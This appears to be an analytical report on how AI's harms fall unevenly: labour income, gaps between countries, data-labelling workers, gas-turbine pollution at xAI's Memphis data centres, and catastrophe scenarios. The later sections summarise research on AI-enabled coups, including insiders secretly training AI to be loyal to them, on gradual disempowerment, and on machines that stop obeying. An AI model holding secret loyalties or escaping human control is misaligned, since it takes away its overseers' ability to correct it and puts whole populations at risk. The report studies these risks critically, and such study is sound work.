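Whether AI will further reduce workers' share of national income depends on how far it replaces workers and how much new work it creates. It could raise that share if cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the example, an $11,000 rise in national income per worker from new kinds of human work would easily reverse the loss.

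The owners in the example could also compensate everyone else. Restoring the 90 workers' old incomes would cost $324,000, about 8 percent of the new income from capital, and would still leave each owner far richer than before. But this payment would not happen automatically. People would have to vote for it or force it through, and workers may find that harder once their labour is no longer needed.

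## Gaps between countries and the local costs of building AI

Within a country, voters can tax the people who gain from AI and compensate those who lose, but they can't do this across a border. A clerk in Manila who loses her job to an American company's software has no vote on how the United States taxes that company, and her own government loses the income tax she used to pay.

Forty experts from every region warn in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that countries which rely on taxing labour could run short of revenue if AI shifts income to capital owned by a few firms in a few countries. They also find that most countries depend on AI systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt to local needs.

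### Who has the computers and who uses AI

The panel's figures for 2025, set beside population, look like this:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Per person, the United States has about 140 times as much of this computing power as the countries in the last column. The count excludes undisclosed clusters. The panel expects the largest American cloud companies to spend about $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, roughly three times what the rest of the world spends.

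Far more countries use AI than can build it. According to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries. But those countries have roughly 85 percent of the world's people. By these figures, about 12 percent of their population uses AI, compared with about 29 percent in rich countries. Use ranges from close to 5 percent of people in many low-income economies to two in three in some high-income ones.

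Microsoft estimates that 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States, so a country can use AI heavily without owning much of the world's computing power. The average was 24.7 percent in the global North and 14.1 percent in the global South, up from 22.9 and 13.1 percent six months earlier. The gap between North and South grew by almost a percentage point, while the ratio between them stayed at about 1.75.

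### When missing out becomes harm

A country that doesn't use AI isn't necessarily worse off than before. Suppose a farmer sells ten tonnes of maize a year at $200 a tonne and has no access to AI crop forecasts. If farmers elsewhere start using them and the price stays the same, she still earns $2,000 and has only missed a benefit. If their bigger harvests lower the price to $160, her income falls to $1,600, and AI has harmed her even though she has never used it. Her neighbours who buy maize gain from the lower price, so her country could gain or lose overall.

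UNDP compares AI to the industrial revolution. In 1800 most countries were poor and incomes differed little between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer than the rest. Many farmers in countries without factories missed the benefits and lived much as their grandparents had, while Indian weavers were harmed because they lost customers to British mills.

A missed benefit can still matter more than a harm. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and has saved thousands from blindness. Someone who goes blind from the disease in a country without such screening has not been harmed by AI, but has lost far more than the maize farmer.

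Depending on a foreign AI service can also cause harm if the supplier withdraws it. A hospital that has dismissed its typists and moved its records to the service may have to cancel operations, while one that never adopted it loses nothing. In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, Microsoft cut off the company's access to its own email and data. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service within days. The case involved ordinary office software, but an AI supplier could cut off a customer in the same way.

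Governments can also restrict other countries' access to AI chips. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, exempting 18 allies. A new administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. Governments of the restricted countries had little influence over either decision.

### Weak cyber defence

AI progress can harm countries with weak cyber defences even if they adopt no AI themselves. When a software maker fixes a security flaw, the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. If attackers need 30 days to turn that knowledge into a working attack, a ministry whose two technicians take 21 days to install the fix is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the ministry is exposed for 20 days, even though its defences have not weakened.

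This is a realistic worry. The UN panel describes an AI model that turned publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. In spring 2026 developers limited their best models for finding such flaws to selected organisations, which kept the models from criminals but also from most of the world's governments.

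The same models protect people in countries without access to them. Firefox's developers made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before, and anyone who updates the browser benefits. The panel concludes that the global South is disproportionately exposed, partly because it relies on foreign software and has fewer people to repair the damage. This is plausible, but the panel doesn't estimate how much extra damage poorer countries suffer.

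### Little say over the rules

The panel also repeats a popular statistic that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions about governing AI. The number comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. The report examined seven prominent initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

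The figure excludes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which small countries did have a say, so it measures absence from groups founded mostly by rich countries. It is also two years old and predates the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Still, taking part in such talks gives a government little control over a model whose training data and safeguards are chosen by a private company. According to the panel, private firms produced 91 percent of 2025's notable models.

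### Evidence that poorer countries gain

Open models reduce this dependence. The supplier can't withdraw a model that is already on a hospital's own computer, and patients' records never have to leave the country. Local developers can also adapt the model. The panel cites an AI assistant in one country's national health app that assessed patients with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a foreign product. Price also matters. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot built on an open model, two to four times as much as people in other regions. But small open models protect speakers of rarer languages least, and people who want to misuse them can remove their safeguards.

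OpenAI and outside economists reported in September 2025 that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Because the poorest countries are starting from a low base, the gap in adoption, measured in percentage points, can still widen for a while.

Some of the best evidence of a benefit comes from a randomised trial in Sierra Leone that Google DeepMind reported in June 2026. Eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically learn in a year. A gain of that size would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile of the class. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor could narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries while widening the gap within a classroom.

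Google was testing its own product. The design of a tutor also matters a great deal. In a trial described by the UN panel, with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who had an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than others in practice sessions but worse on a later test. A version that gave hints largely avoided this problem.

### The people who label the data

Some poorer countries supply cheap labour for building AI. A developer training a filter to recognise descriptions of child abuse needs people to read and label thousands of examples.

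In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had given this work to Sama, a contractor in Nairobi. Workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. They read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them graphic accounts of abuse, torture and suicide. Sama disputed this account, saying that workers read about 70 passages, could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and had access to counselling, and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

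At the time, the legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52 an hour, so the pay was low but ordinary. The psychological injury is a clearer harm than the low pay, because a worker who chose this job over a worse one may have gained from the wage, even if most of the money went elsewhere.

The most detailed medical evidence concerns people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama. In December 2024 lawyers filed a Kenyan psychiatrist's assessments of 144 former moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. He diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder and rated most cases as severe or worse. Facebook moderators see material similar to what workers label for chatbots, and their decisions also help train automatic filters, though the two jobs are different. The assessments don't show how common the disorder is among all moderators, because people who join a lawsuit are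 more likely to be ill than their colleagues.

Broader studies have a similar weakness. Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 76 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya for a 2025 study, but didn't choose them at random. It recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and depression. American data workers aren't well off either. A union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them in 2025 and found that the median respondent earned $15 an hour and a quarter relied on public assistance.

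The workers' legal position differs more sharply. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators, at least $1,000 each. In Kenya, Meta argued that local courts had no power over it, and the Court of Appeal rejected this only in September 2024, more than two years after the first moderator sued. Kenyan workers can also lose their work with little warning, as they did in March 2024 when the American company Scale AI closed its labelling platform to people in Kenya.

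### From electricity demand to air, water and bills

Data centres used about 4.7 percent of American electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A large data centre can wait years for a connection to the grid. Connecting it can raise other customers' bills, while burning gas on site instead may harm the neighbours' health.

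In the grid region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, power plants bid each year for payments for being available to supply electricity, and every plant gets the same price. When planners expect more demand and few new plants are added, that price rises and so do all customers' bills. The region's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of these payments for the year from June 2025 to data centres. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

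New demand can also lower bills, because more customers share the fixed cost of power lines. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. The effect depends on spare grid capacity, which is now running out in several regions.

Data centres' water use is similarly small in total but can strain local supplies. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. American ones used about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, around 0.1 percent of what the country's public water systems supply. The share can be much higher in a town that relies on the same aquifer as a very large data centre.

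Burning gas makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs and can contribute to asthma. Further downwind, nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. Treating the exhaust with selective catalytic reduction cuts these emissions from about 0.46 kilograms per megawatt-hour to 0.04, according to Qiang and colleagues.

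### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The best-documented dispute concerns xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. In 2024 the company built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines, which eventually numbered 35. County officials first said the turbines needed no permit, but in July 2025 they issued one for 15 turbines.

For its second data centre, Colossus 2, the company put turbines on trailers just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In August 2025 it planned to use 16 turbines, and by June 2026 there were at least 60, according to court records cited in a letter to Elon Musk from Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in Congress. Pallone (2026) calls this an apparent attempt to evade regulation. Mississippi has issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with pollution controls, but the company hasn't finished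 building them.

Evidence about the first site is mixed. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee analysed satellite data and found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3 percent, while peak levels right beside the data centre had risen by 79 percent. In June 2025 the city announced that none of the ten pollutants it had tested for was at a dangerous level, but critics objected that the tests left out a key pollutant (De Chant, 2025, *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions*). A University of Memphis professor concluded that, if xAI's own figures were accurate, the turbines did not threaten air quality (The Daily Memphian, *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality*). These results are compatible, because turbines can cause short peaks without making the average unsafe.

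The evidence about the second site is much stronger. Qiang and colleagues compared satellite readings from April to July 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide within five kilometres of the turbines had risen by about half, relative to the surrounding area. It was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the United States since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and its location shifted with the wind. Two nearby power plants emitted far too little to explain it.

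Researchers disagree about how much the turbines emit. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, worked backwards from the satellite readings. Qiang and colleagues worked forwards from the turbine models and their running time. The plaintiffs' lawyers give a figure for what the turbines are able to emit in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), more than 5,000 tons a year, which is about 520 kilograms an hour:

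| | Nitrogen oxides (kilograms per hour) |
|---|---|
| Limit for the 41 permanent turbines | 47 |
| Qiang and colleagues, April to July 2026 | 216 |
| What the turbines are able to emit, from Earthjustice's figure | about 520 |
| Gauld and colleagues, average after February 2026 | 870 |

The highest estimate is well above what even the company's opponents say the turbines can produce, so the lower estimate seems more plausible unless the turbines run much dirtier than specified. The lower estimate is still more than four times the limit for the permanent plant.

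### Who breathes the pollution

Qiang and colleagues drew a boundary around the area with the largest increase and counted about 116,000 people inside it. Of these, 76 percent are Black and 27 percent live below the poverty line, compared with 52 and 18 percent in Shelby County, which includes Memphis. Mississippi authorised the turbines, but two-thirds of the people in the area live in Tennessee. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away.

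The study's main estimate is that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year across several states, not just among those 116,000 people. Half of the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres away. Mississippi has 18 percent of the total, Tennessee 35 percent and other states the rest. The estimate covers only fine particles that form from nitrogen oxides over hours in the air. It leaves out asthma and other effects of nitrogen dioxide itself, which would fall mostly on the neighbourhoods nearby. Other models and assumptions give 5.4 to 8.5 deaths. If the emissions were as high as Gauld and colleagues think, the main estimate would rise to about 18.

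The argument will continue over the permanent plant. A study commissioned by the plaintiffs' lawyers put its health costs at $30 million to $44 million a year (Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026)). Qiang and colleagues estimate $49 million for the temporary turbines, which emit about five times as much nitrogen oxide as the permanent plant is allowed to. The figures are close despite this difference in emissions partly because the lawyers' study counts more kinds of illness and includes the particles that turbines emit directly.

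Fitting pollution controls to new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times what the controls cost over 30 years. But the controls would cost more than the damage they prevented during a temporary stay at one site, or within Mississippi alone. So Mississippi, which could require the controls, has a weak financial reason to do so.

### The company's reply and the court case

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 for running the turbines without air permits. The company replied that turbines on trailers are "mobile" and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that such lawsuits by private groups are unconstitutional.

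The federal government sided with xAI in June, arguing that the case threatened national security because the armed forces rely on Grok. According to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, the Defense Department disclosed that Grok had been used to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. The judge ruled in October that the government can't end the case on its own. The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can (Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

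On 30 October the judge, Debra Brown, also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but she has rejected its main reason for running the turbines without a permit.

### What the neighbours get in return

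xAI promised Memphis an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, which would spare the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. In April 2026 the company put the project on hold to finish Colossus 2, and the mayor later said that construction might not resume until March 2027.

Tax revenue is a more reliable benefit. In 2025, the Memphis city council voted to spend a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles of the company's site. Loudoun County, Virginia, has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world. They bring in around $900 million a year in tax, or about $2,000 per resident, which helps keep other property taxes low. But Virginia also exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, and that exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 budget year. Taxpayers across the state share that cost, including those in counties without data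 centres.

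## Catastrophes that some people would survive

AI could contribute to disasters that kill millions, such as an engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure, and some people would have a far better chance of surviving than others. In the most extreme scenario, a small group with obedient AI deliberately kills most of humanity because the group no longer needs other people.

### Who died in 1918

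The 1918 influenza reached nearly every country, but death rates varied enormously. Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, used death records to estimate deaths beyond the usual number. They compared 27 countries, 24 American states and nine Indian provinces, according to CIDRAP News' *Study* (2006). Wisconsin lost 0.25 percent of its population, while the Central Provinces and Berar in India lost 7.8 percent, about 31 times the share. Scientific American's *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People* gives 0.2 percent for Denmark, which would make the ratio almost 40, though rounding matters a lot at rates this low.

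Income accounted for about half of the variation in death rates. Where income per person was 10 percent higher, the death rate was typically 9 to 10 percent lower, so a country twice as rich would have had about half the death rate. Doctors had no antibiotics or influenza vaccine, so people in richer places probably survived more often because they were better fed, had fewer other diseases and had someone to nurse them.

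Location could matter even more than income. *Back to the Future*, a review of research on the 1918 flu pandemic, lists 236 deaths per 1,000 people in Western Samoa and none in American Samoa. The governor of American Samoa kept infected ships out, while a ship from Auckland landed sick passengers in Western Samoa. The two populations lived in similar ways, so the difference came almost entirely from exposure.

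The 1918 influenza pandemic didn't widen every existing disparity. It killed mostly young adults, who normally survive influenza. *Race and 1918 Influenza Pandemic in the United States* reports that Black Americans had higher death rates than white Americans throughout the twentieth century except in 1918, when the difference disappeared. A study of 14 cities covered in the same review found that Black residents still died of influenza at higher rates in all but one city, but that white death rates had risen more steeply, which narrowed the gap.

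The comparisons between countries also depend on the accuracy of the records. Official records suggest that Japan lost 0.47 to 0.88 percent of its people, which would be one of the lower death rates. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts instead and estimated about 3.7 percent, similar to other parts of Asia. A factor of 31 between two particular regions could therefore be quite inaccurate, although bad records can hardly explain the whole pattern.

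### Would the same people die today?

Murray and colleagues estimated that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96 percent of them in developing countries. About 85 percent of the world's people lived in those countries, so the average person there would have been about four times as likely to die as someone in a rich country.

Some experts thought even this was too optimistic about rich countries. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson noted that the estimate assumed a death rate in the developed world only a third as high as in 1918. It implied 297,000 deaths in the United States, while government planners expected 1.9 million. Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, argued that rich countries rely on just-in-time deliveries, have almost no spare hospital beds and import most of their medicines. If shops were empty, a subsistence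 farmer might cope better than someone in Chicago.

Covid-19 was a partial test of how much wealth protects people in a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with 15 percent of them in high-income countries, close to those countries' share of the world's population. Covid mostly killed old people, and rich countries have older populations. Wealth probably still saved many lives, particularly once vaccines arrived, but age can affect who dies from a disease as much as income does.

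Which countries an AI-assisted disaster hurts most could depend on the kind of disaster. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers the possibility that language models will help more states or terrorist groups obtain biological weapons, which they might use on purpose or release by accident. If the disease spread like influenza, countries with good hospitals and early access to vaccines would probably lose a smaller share of their people. A cyberattack on power grids might hurt those same countries more than others, because they tend to depend more on electricity and long supply chains.

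Bales is mainly concerned that such harms would interact, doing more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a disease kills 1 percent of patients who get hospital care and 3 percent of those who don't. A cyberattack that shuts the hospitals for a month might kill few people in a normal year, but during an epidemic of this disease it would triple the deaths among patients who would otherwise have had care. A country with weak cyber defences could therefore suffer far more than its neighbour from the same disease.

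### What happens when rulers don't need people

In an ordinary disaster, governments have a selfish reason to save lives, since they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove that reason. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them through votes and purchases, and partly because both depend on human labour. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to shoot.

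They argue that people lose influence as AI replaces them. Firms that use AI for most of their work outcompete firms that don't, so wages shrink as a share of income. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it has less to gain from keeping people educated and healthy. Automated police can stop the protests that used to restrain the government. These changes reinforce each other, because companies that have replaced their workers have more money to lobby against limits on replacing workers.

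People might remain comfortable but lose all influence over what happens to them. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction without anyone planning it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the result of many agents' actions.

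*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs more defence than it usually gets. Mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis that cuts off the money for data centres, or bring to power a government that bans some uses of AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries and firms that hold back would fall behind, but that argument holds only if enough of their competitors continue.

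*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a similar process in which some people stay on top. Its argument starts from the fact that leaders today "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to stop investing in ordinary people, much as some governments that live off oil have done, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

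Two oil producers show how much the outcome can vary. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had the same rulers for decades:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person per year, 1995 to 2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
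| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Oman's rulers didn't need their subjects' taxes either, yet they built hospitals and schools. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend more on welfare the more they fear losing power, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the 1970s. If that's right, a ruler whose automated police could crush any rebellion would have less reason to spend on welfare.

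Norway is a better reason for hope. It saved its oil income in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite found that fairly strong democracies generally avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. If the analogy holds, the quality of a country's institutions when AI income arrives could matter more than the amount.

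Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and people still have to pump it, guard it and govern the country. That is plausible if AI and robots replace people in all three jobs. No country has come close to this, so we can only guess what would happen if a government didn't need people at all. The oil states are evidence only about what happens when governments need people less.

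### Seizing power on purpose

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research group, published a study of how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. Insiders at an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to them, and the army might later buy those systems. A few people with sole access to the best models could also plan better than everyone else.

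These plots would get around a real obstacle, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers surrounded the parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and the president lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Officers later testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag the lawmakers out. A robot programmed to obey the president would have carried out those orders, unless its makers had trained it to refuse illegal ones.

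Nobody has yet used AI to replace the soldiers in a coup. But there have been hundreds of coup attempts since 1945, so some people would want to. It is uncertain whether a small group could get control of enough capable AI before anyone noticed.

### Killing without helpers

A writer who posts on the online forum LessWrong as YonatanK takes the argument a step further. In 2025 YonatanK asked people who worry about human extinction to consider "asymmetric" AI risk, in which a few people use AI that obeys them to kill nearly everyone else. The essay site *Populectomy.ai* gives this outcome its name, modelled on words for surgical removal. The argument can be set out in five steps:

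1. Killing very many people has always required many willing helpers.
2. Those helpers don't want to be killed themselves, so groups have usually gained more by cooperating with their rivals than by trying to eliminate them.
3. AI will allow a small group to do without helpers, because machines can do the killing and also produce what the group needs.
4. Such a group will have a motive to kill, since eliminating its rivals would end the competition with them for good.
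5. Restraint will therefore weaken, and we should expect some group to kill most of humanity.

YonatanK stresses that people have these incentives, and that the AI needn't want anything. The AI could also be less capable than a human in most respects, as long as it could run weapons and factories. After the killing, the survivors could stop developing AI, which would then be an unnecessary danger to them.

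If an AI's owners are killers, making it do what they want doesn't protect anyone else. YonatanK concludes that AI is "guaranteed to be lethal for the average person", whether it obeys or not. The five steps don't support that conclusion, even if they are all true, because people with the means and motive to kill won't necessarily do it.

A related post, *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, argues that mass death could happen without artificial superintelligence (ASI) and without anyone hating the victims. Countries compete for power, and most of their farms, shops and factories exist to supply people. Once AI does the work, a government could kill its own population or let it starve, and use the resources for weapons. The post concludes that any country that refused to do this would be overrun by one that had.

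Ruthless military competition might make people very poor without making it worthwhile for governments to kill them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy and military spending about 3 percent, so diverting all consumer spending to the military would multiply its budget by 24. But feeding and housing everyone at a very basic level, for perhaps $5,000 a person, would take only about 6 percent of the economy. A government that did this could still spend 67 percent on the military, compared with 73 percent for a rival that killed its people. That is about 8 percent less, which is hardly enough to guarantee defeat. If the economy grew, keeping people alive would take an even smaller share.

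### Who loses in each scenario

The scenarios differ most in who ends up in control and in what somebody has to intend:

| Scenario | Who loses | Who gains or stays in control | What somebody has to intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly everyone, eventually including owners and rulers | AI systems, though some people gain for a while | Nothing beyond ordinary competition |
| The intelligence curse | Most people who live from their work | Governments, AI companies and owners of capital | Only their own profit or power |
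| AI-enabled coup | Everyone outside the group, including other politicians and business leaders | The people who seize power | A seizure of power |
| Competition between states | Most people in every country | Governments that win the race | The sacrifice of their own citizens to free resources |
| Populectomy | Most of humanity | The killers and anyone they spare | Mass killing |

Gradual disempowerment comes closest to being a shared risk, because even billionaires would eventually lose control. But it could easily pass through a stage that looks like the intelligence curse, with owners growing rich while workers lose their incomes. A populectomy would be the most unequal outcome. It would also require the most of its perpetrators, who would need at least as much power as a successful coup could give them and the wish to use it for killing. It therefore can't be more likely than a small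 group gaining that power.

### How many helpers does mass killing take?

The claim that mass killing needs many helpers has good historical support. Rwanda's genocide killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days in 1994, and the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. But most of these helpers had no reason to think they would be next, because the organisers told them the enemy was the Tutsi minority. A killer's need for helpers has never protected a minority whose neighbours were willing to join in. It mainly protects majorities, so majorities would lose most if AI made helpers unnecessary.

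Nuclear weapons have also weakened the claim since 1945. A submarine with a crew of about 150 can carry enough warheads to kill millions of people. Nobody has used that power, which is evidence that people can show restraint even when a small group could kill millions. But a nuclear attack invites retaliation and ruins what the attacker might have wanted to take. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI-controlled weapons might allow an attacker to capture farms and factories intact.

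No one knows whether AI will make helpers unnecessary. Armies already use AI to find targets and steer drones, but people still build the drones, mine the metals, repair the machines and run the power stations. A group that depended on 200,000 technicians would have to keep them alive and reasonably loyal, which would probably mean keeping their families alive too. The number of survivors would depend on how many people the group still needed or cared about, which could be a few thousand or an entire nation.

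### Would anyone want to do it?

One reply to YonatanK is that the leaders of great powers would rather disarm their rivals than exterminate them, and past conquerors did usually tax or enslave the people they defeated. YonatanK could answer that they did so because they needed the labour, so this history can't show what conquerors would do if they didn't need it.

History gives mixed evidence on whether people are safer when those in power need their labor. German troops killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1908, although the colony's governor objected that it needed them as workers. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, the president's circle had oil money and little need for most of the population's labor. It left them in poverty but didn't exterminate them, and the population more than tripled between 1980 and 2010.

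A group that could kill billions of people at little risk to itself may also have less motive to do so, because it could presumably disarm and police them at little risk and then have no rivals to fear. The motive is strongest earlier, while several groups are racing each other and each worries that another will strike first, but the obvious targets then are rival governments and companies. A farmer in Malawi would be in danger mainly if the weapons couldn't be confined to those targets, or if the winners wanted the land.

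One group would be enough to cause such a catastrophe, even if most rulers never would. As an invented example, if 20 groups eventually had the means, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of wanting to use them this way, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one wanted to. But the other groups would have a strong reason to stop it, so whether more groups means more danger depends on whether attack or defence is easier.

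### Rivals and disobedient machines

Nuclear deterrence is the best-tested check of this kind. A reader of *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* replied that drones are better than guns in battle but don't replace nuclear weapons, so a country that fell behind in AI could still retaliate if attacked. Deterrence helps protect citizens of nuclear powers and their allies from foreign attack, but it does little for people in other countries. It does nothing for people whose own government turns on them, because other countries are unlikely to attack a nuclear power to save its citizens.

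Bales assumes that for the next few decades, no single actor will be able to ignore united opposition from the rest of the world. He notes that other countries could check American power even after the Cold War. That is good evidence about the past, but he adopts the assumption to set up his scenario and doesn't argue for it. A government or company with a large enough lead in AI might be able to ignore such opposition, and nobody knows how large a lead that would take.

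The AI might also stop obeying. A group that had killed or dismissed everyone who could check its machines would depend on those machines to survive, and if they turned out to have other goals, the group could die with everyone else. YonatanK replies that fairly simple systems would be enough, but simple systems need more people to maintain and direct them, and those people could refuse. A populectomy therefore seems to require AI that can replace nearly all human help and that a few people still control completely. Such AI may be possible, but none of the arguments shows that it would stay obedient for long.

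### Oppression or extinction?

If a group killed 99.9 percent of humanity, about eight million people would survive. This partial catastrophe would not be extinction, but it could still be existential, depending on what the survivors did. They might repopulate the planet within a few centuries and lose little of humanity's long-term potential, or they might set up a permanent, dystopian dictatorship, which Bales counts as an existential catastrophe.

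Some readers therefore class YonatanK's scenario with tyranny rather than extinction. The label makes no difference to the people killed, but it does affect what forecasts measure. Someone who gave extinction a probability of zero and this scenario 5 percent would report no extinction risk, even though they believed almost everyone alive faced a 5 percent chance of being killed. How to weigh those deaths against the loss of all future generations is a separate moral question.

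YonatanK thinks that asking what AI will do to "humanity" hides this possibility, because the survivors would be human and fully in charge. The criticism is fair, but this scenario is the most conjectural of those covered here. Loss of bargaining power has partial precedents in the oil states, and people regularly attempt coups. But no group has ever been able to live without nearly everyone else, so there is no record of what such a group would do.

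## Who has reason to prevent uneven harm

A company that releases an AI system collects the revenue, while other people usually bear most of the harm. The expert panel on AI risks held developers largely responsible but considered the people affected more vulnerable. A developer that loses little when its system hurts someone has little selfish reason to prevent that harm, but it does have a selfish reason to prevent extinction, which would kill its own staff too.

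A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. It assumes that developers care only about themselves, which is unfair to many of them.

### When someone else bears the harm

Suppose a developer would gain *b* from releasing a system that causes expected harm *H*, and would bear a share *s* of that harm. A selfish developer releases the system if its gain is larger than its own loss:

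*b > s × H*

If the developer gains 10 and the total harm is 100, the developer goes ahead whenever its share of the harm is below 0.1. Society as a whole, including the developer, then ends up 90 worse off.

Developers usually bear only a small share of the harm when it falls on people unlike them. If face recognition software makes a false match, police may arrest the wrong person. The developer might lose sales, but its customers are police forces, not the people they wrongly arrest. The threat of lost sales puts more pressure on a chatbot company because the people it might hurt are its own users, but the users in most danger bring in a tiny part of its revenue.

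### When the developer would die too

Now suppose the system has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and the developer values their own life at 300. Their expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain of 10, so they refrain even if no law requires it.

This protection fails if the gain is large enough. A developer that stood to gain 20 would accept the risk, including a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion other people, whose lives it doesn't count.

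It also fails if the developer doesn't believe in the danger. With a gain of 10, anyone who puts the risk below 3.3 percent goes ahead. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If ten developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of underestimating the risk that badly, the chance that at least one did would be 89 percent.

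Competition can remove the deterrent even for a developer that estimates the risk correctly. If a rival would certainly build the same system, refusing gives up the gain of 10 and prevents no harm. If the rival would build it with probability *q*, refusing reduces the developer's expected loss by only 15 × (1 − *q*), assuming that two such systems are no more dangerous than one. The developer then goes ahead if it thinks *q* is above one-third. Heads of several AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept building, so at least one of these exceptions presumably applies to them.

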